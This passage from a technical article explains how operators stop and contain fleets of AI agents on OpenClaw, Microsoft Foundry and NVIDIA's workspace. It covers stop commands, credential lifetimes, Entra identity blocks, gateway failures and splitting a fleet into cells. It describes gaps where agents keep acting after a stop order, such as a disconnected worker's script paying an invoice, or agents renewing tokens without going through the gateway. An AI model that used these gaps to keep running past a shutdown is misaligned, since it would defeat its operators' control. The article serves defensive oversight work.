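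The refusal also has to stay in place. On OpenClaw, messages that arrive while a session is stopping don't restart its worker, but a later message can start a replacement machine. An administrator can prevent that by deleting the cloud profile, the saved settings that OpenClaw uses to rent machines. Foundry has a similar problem because it creates a session the first time someone uses it. If the customer ends 1,000 sessions but the agent still accepts requests, users can start 1,000 more.

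The operator must also decide whether to save the agents' work. OpenClaw's normal stop collects changed files before it destroys a machine, while a forced stop discards them. Only an administrator can order a forced stop. It makes sense for a session that is doing damage, but it may destroy evidence that an investigator needs.

A forced stop command for an offline laptop succeeds without waiting for the laptop to reconnect, so OpenClaw could report success for all eight laptops while their programs were still running. An operator should count confirmed shutdowns separately from successful commands.

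### What a disconnected worker can still do

A program on a disconnected worker can keep using outside services, as the script did when it paid an invoice after its worker lost contact. The agent can also keep working if the harness calls the model provider directly, but it can't choose new actions if its model calls pass through the gateway.

The lifetime of the worker's credentials limits how long it can use those services. Suppose each of the 12 unconfirmed workers has a token that lasts 60 minutes and replaces it only when it expires. At a random moment, the tokens' remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes. If nobody can renew a token after the stop order, about six tokens still work after 30 minutes and none after 60.

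Ten-minute tokens would cut the longest wait to ten minutes but require six times as many renewals. The whole fleet would also lose access if the service that issues the tokens failed for ten minutes. An expired token doesn't stop a script that deletes local files or contacts a website that requires no login. To stop such a script, the operator has to disconnect the machine from the network or turn it off.

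The login service must refuse renewals as well, because a worker may be able to reach it without going through the gateway. In Entra, an administrator can disable a single agent's identity or block every agent in the company. The company-wide block requires a paid licence. Microsoft says it covers existing and new identities, but it doesn't prevent anyone from creating more.

Entra applies the block when an agent requests a token, so a token the agent already has may keep working until it expires. Entra's policies for agents are also less detailed than those for people. In March 2026, Microsoft listed location conditions and session controls among the features that did not apply to agents, so an administrator could not limit tokens to agents on the company's network.

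### NVIDIA's workspace and Microsoft's hosted agents

NVIDIA describes a system for companies to build themselves on Red Hat's OpenShift or Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Microsoft runs Foundry's hosted agents for its customers.

| Control | NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace | Microsoft Foundry's hosted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | One virtual machine per user | One sandbox per session |
| Outgoing connections | Blocked unless the company has approved the destination | Private networks; further controls were in preview in October 2026 |
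| Credentials | A proxy keeps passwords away from agents | Each agent has its own Entra identity; customers must keep secrets out of its software image |
| Changes to business systems | A person approves each one | The customer's application decides who may make them |
| Stopping work | The company's own tools for revoking and rebuilding machines | Commands that end sessions, and Entra controls that block identities |

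NVIDIA's design has stricter network and approval controls, but a company has to build it before it offers any protection. The credential proxy is added only in the second of two phases, so a company that stops after the first may have a closed network with passwords still inside the workspaces. Each user has one machine, so a user's sessions may also share files unless the sandbox from the second phase separates them.

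Foundry has more built in. It separates sessions, saves their files and shuts down their computing resources after 15 minutes without a request, according to Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, when hosted agents were still in preview. At that time, customers could run up to 50 active sessions per subscription in each region by default, so a fleet of 1,000 would have needed a higher limit. Microsoft had made hosted agents generally available by July, and the limit may have changed.

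Microsoft tells customers that they remain responsible for authorisation within their applications, how their data is handled and the effects on their business. For example, if 1,000 sessions each issue a permitted $40 refund, Foundry keeps the sessions apart and can record what they did, but the customer has to decide whether a total of $40,000 is too much and build the limit. A company using NVIDIA's design would probably have to do the same, because the quotas in that design cover model use.

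### When the control layer fails

A gateway that holds the keys for 1,000 sessions is a far more valuable target than any one worker. In Entra, agent identities have no credentials of their own. According to Microsoft, the blueprint they are created from obtains tokens for them, giving administrators one place to manage many agents. But according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every agent identity created from it, even those in other companies. Datadog, which sells security software, notes that ordinary third-party applications carry the same risk.

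An emergency stop can also affect more agents than the operator intended. According to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft added a warning that disabling a blueprint everywhere can cause related agents in other companies to fail.

Accidents are probably more common than attacks. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If every model call passes through it, all 1,000 sessions stop during those hours. On OpenClaw, the gateway also holds the session histories, so a company needs backups. For sessions whose files exist only on cloud workers, OpenClaw advises backing up the database and the saved files together.

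An operator can limit the damage by dividing the fleet into separate cells, each with its own gateway and keys. Microsoft similarly recommends that companies using Foundry in several regions give each region its own identity, network, quota and recovery plan. If each of ten 100-session cells is as reliable as the single gateway was, the average loss of working time stays the same, but one failure stops 100 sessions instead of 1,000. The cells can still fail together if they all install the same faulty update, so the operator should update them at different times.

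Cells make it harder to limit total activity. If the 5,000 records an hour are split evenly among the ten cells, each gets 500, and a busy cell may have to refuse work while others have unused capacity. If each cell may read 5,000, the fleet can read 50,000. The cells could share one count, but then they would all depend on the service that keeps it. A stop order also has to reach all ten gateways.

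The operator can also give the gateway many narrow keys, such as one for each code repository, so that a thief who steals one key gets access to one repository instead of 50. The operator then has more keys to issue and renew, and agents will sometimes fail because a key lacks a permission they need. The service that issues the keys also becomes a target, much like an Entra blueprint.

The control layer can also refuse any request that no rule allows, and refuse every request when it can't reach a decision. An attacker then can't get a request through by crashing the layer, but a crash also stops harmless work. Agents also can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule for it. Administrators who tire of these interruptions may write rules that allow too much.

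Workers could keep running through a short outage if they stored recent permission decisions for, say, five minutes. But a worker might then keep using a permission for up to five minutes after an administrator removed it. That may be acceptable for reading public documentation, but probably not for payments.

The emergency stop should not depend on the gateway, since the gateway may have failed or be under an attacker's control. An operator could keep a separate cloud provider account that can turn off machines but can't read their data. Anyone who stole that account's key could shut down the whole fleet, so the operator would have to guard the key closely and still make sure someone on duty could use it at night.
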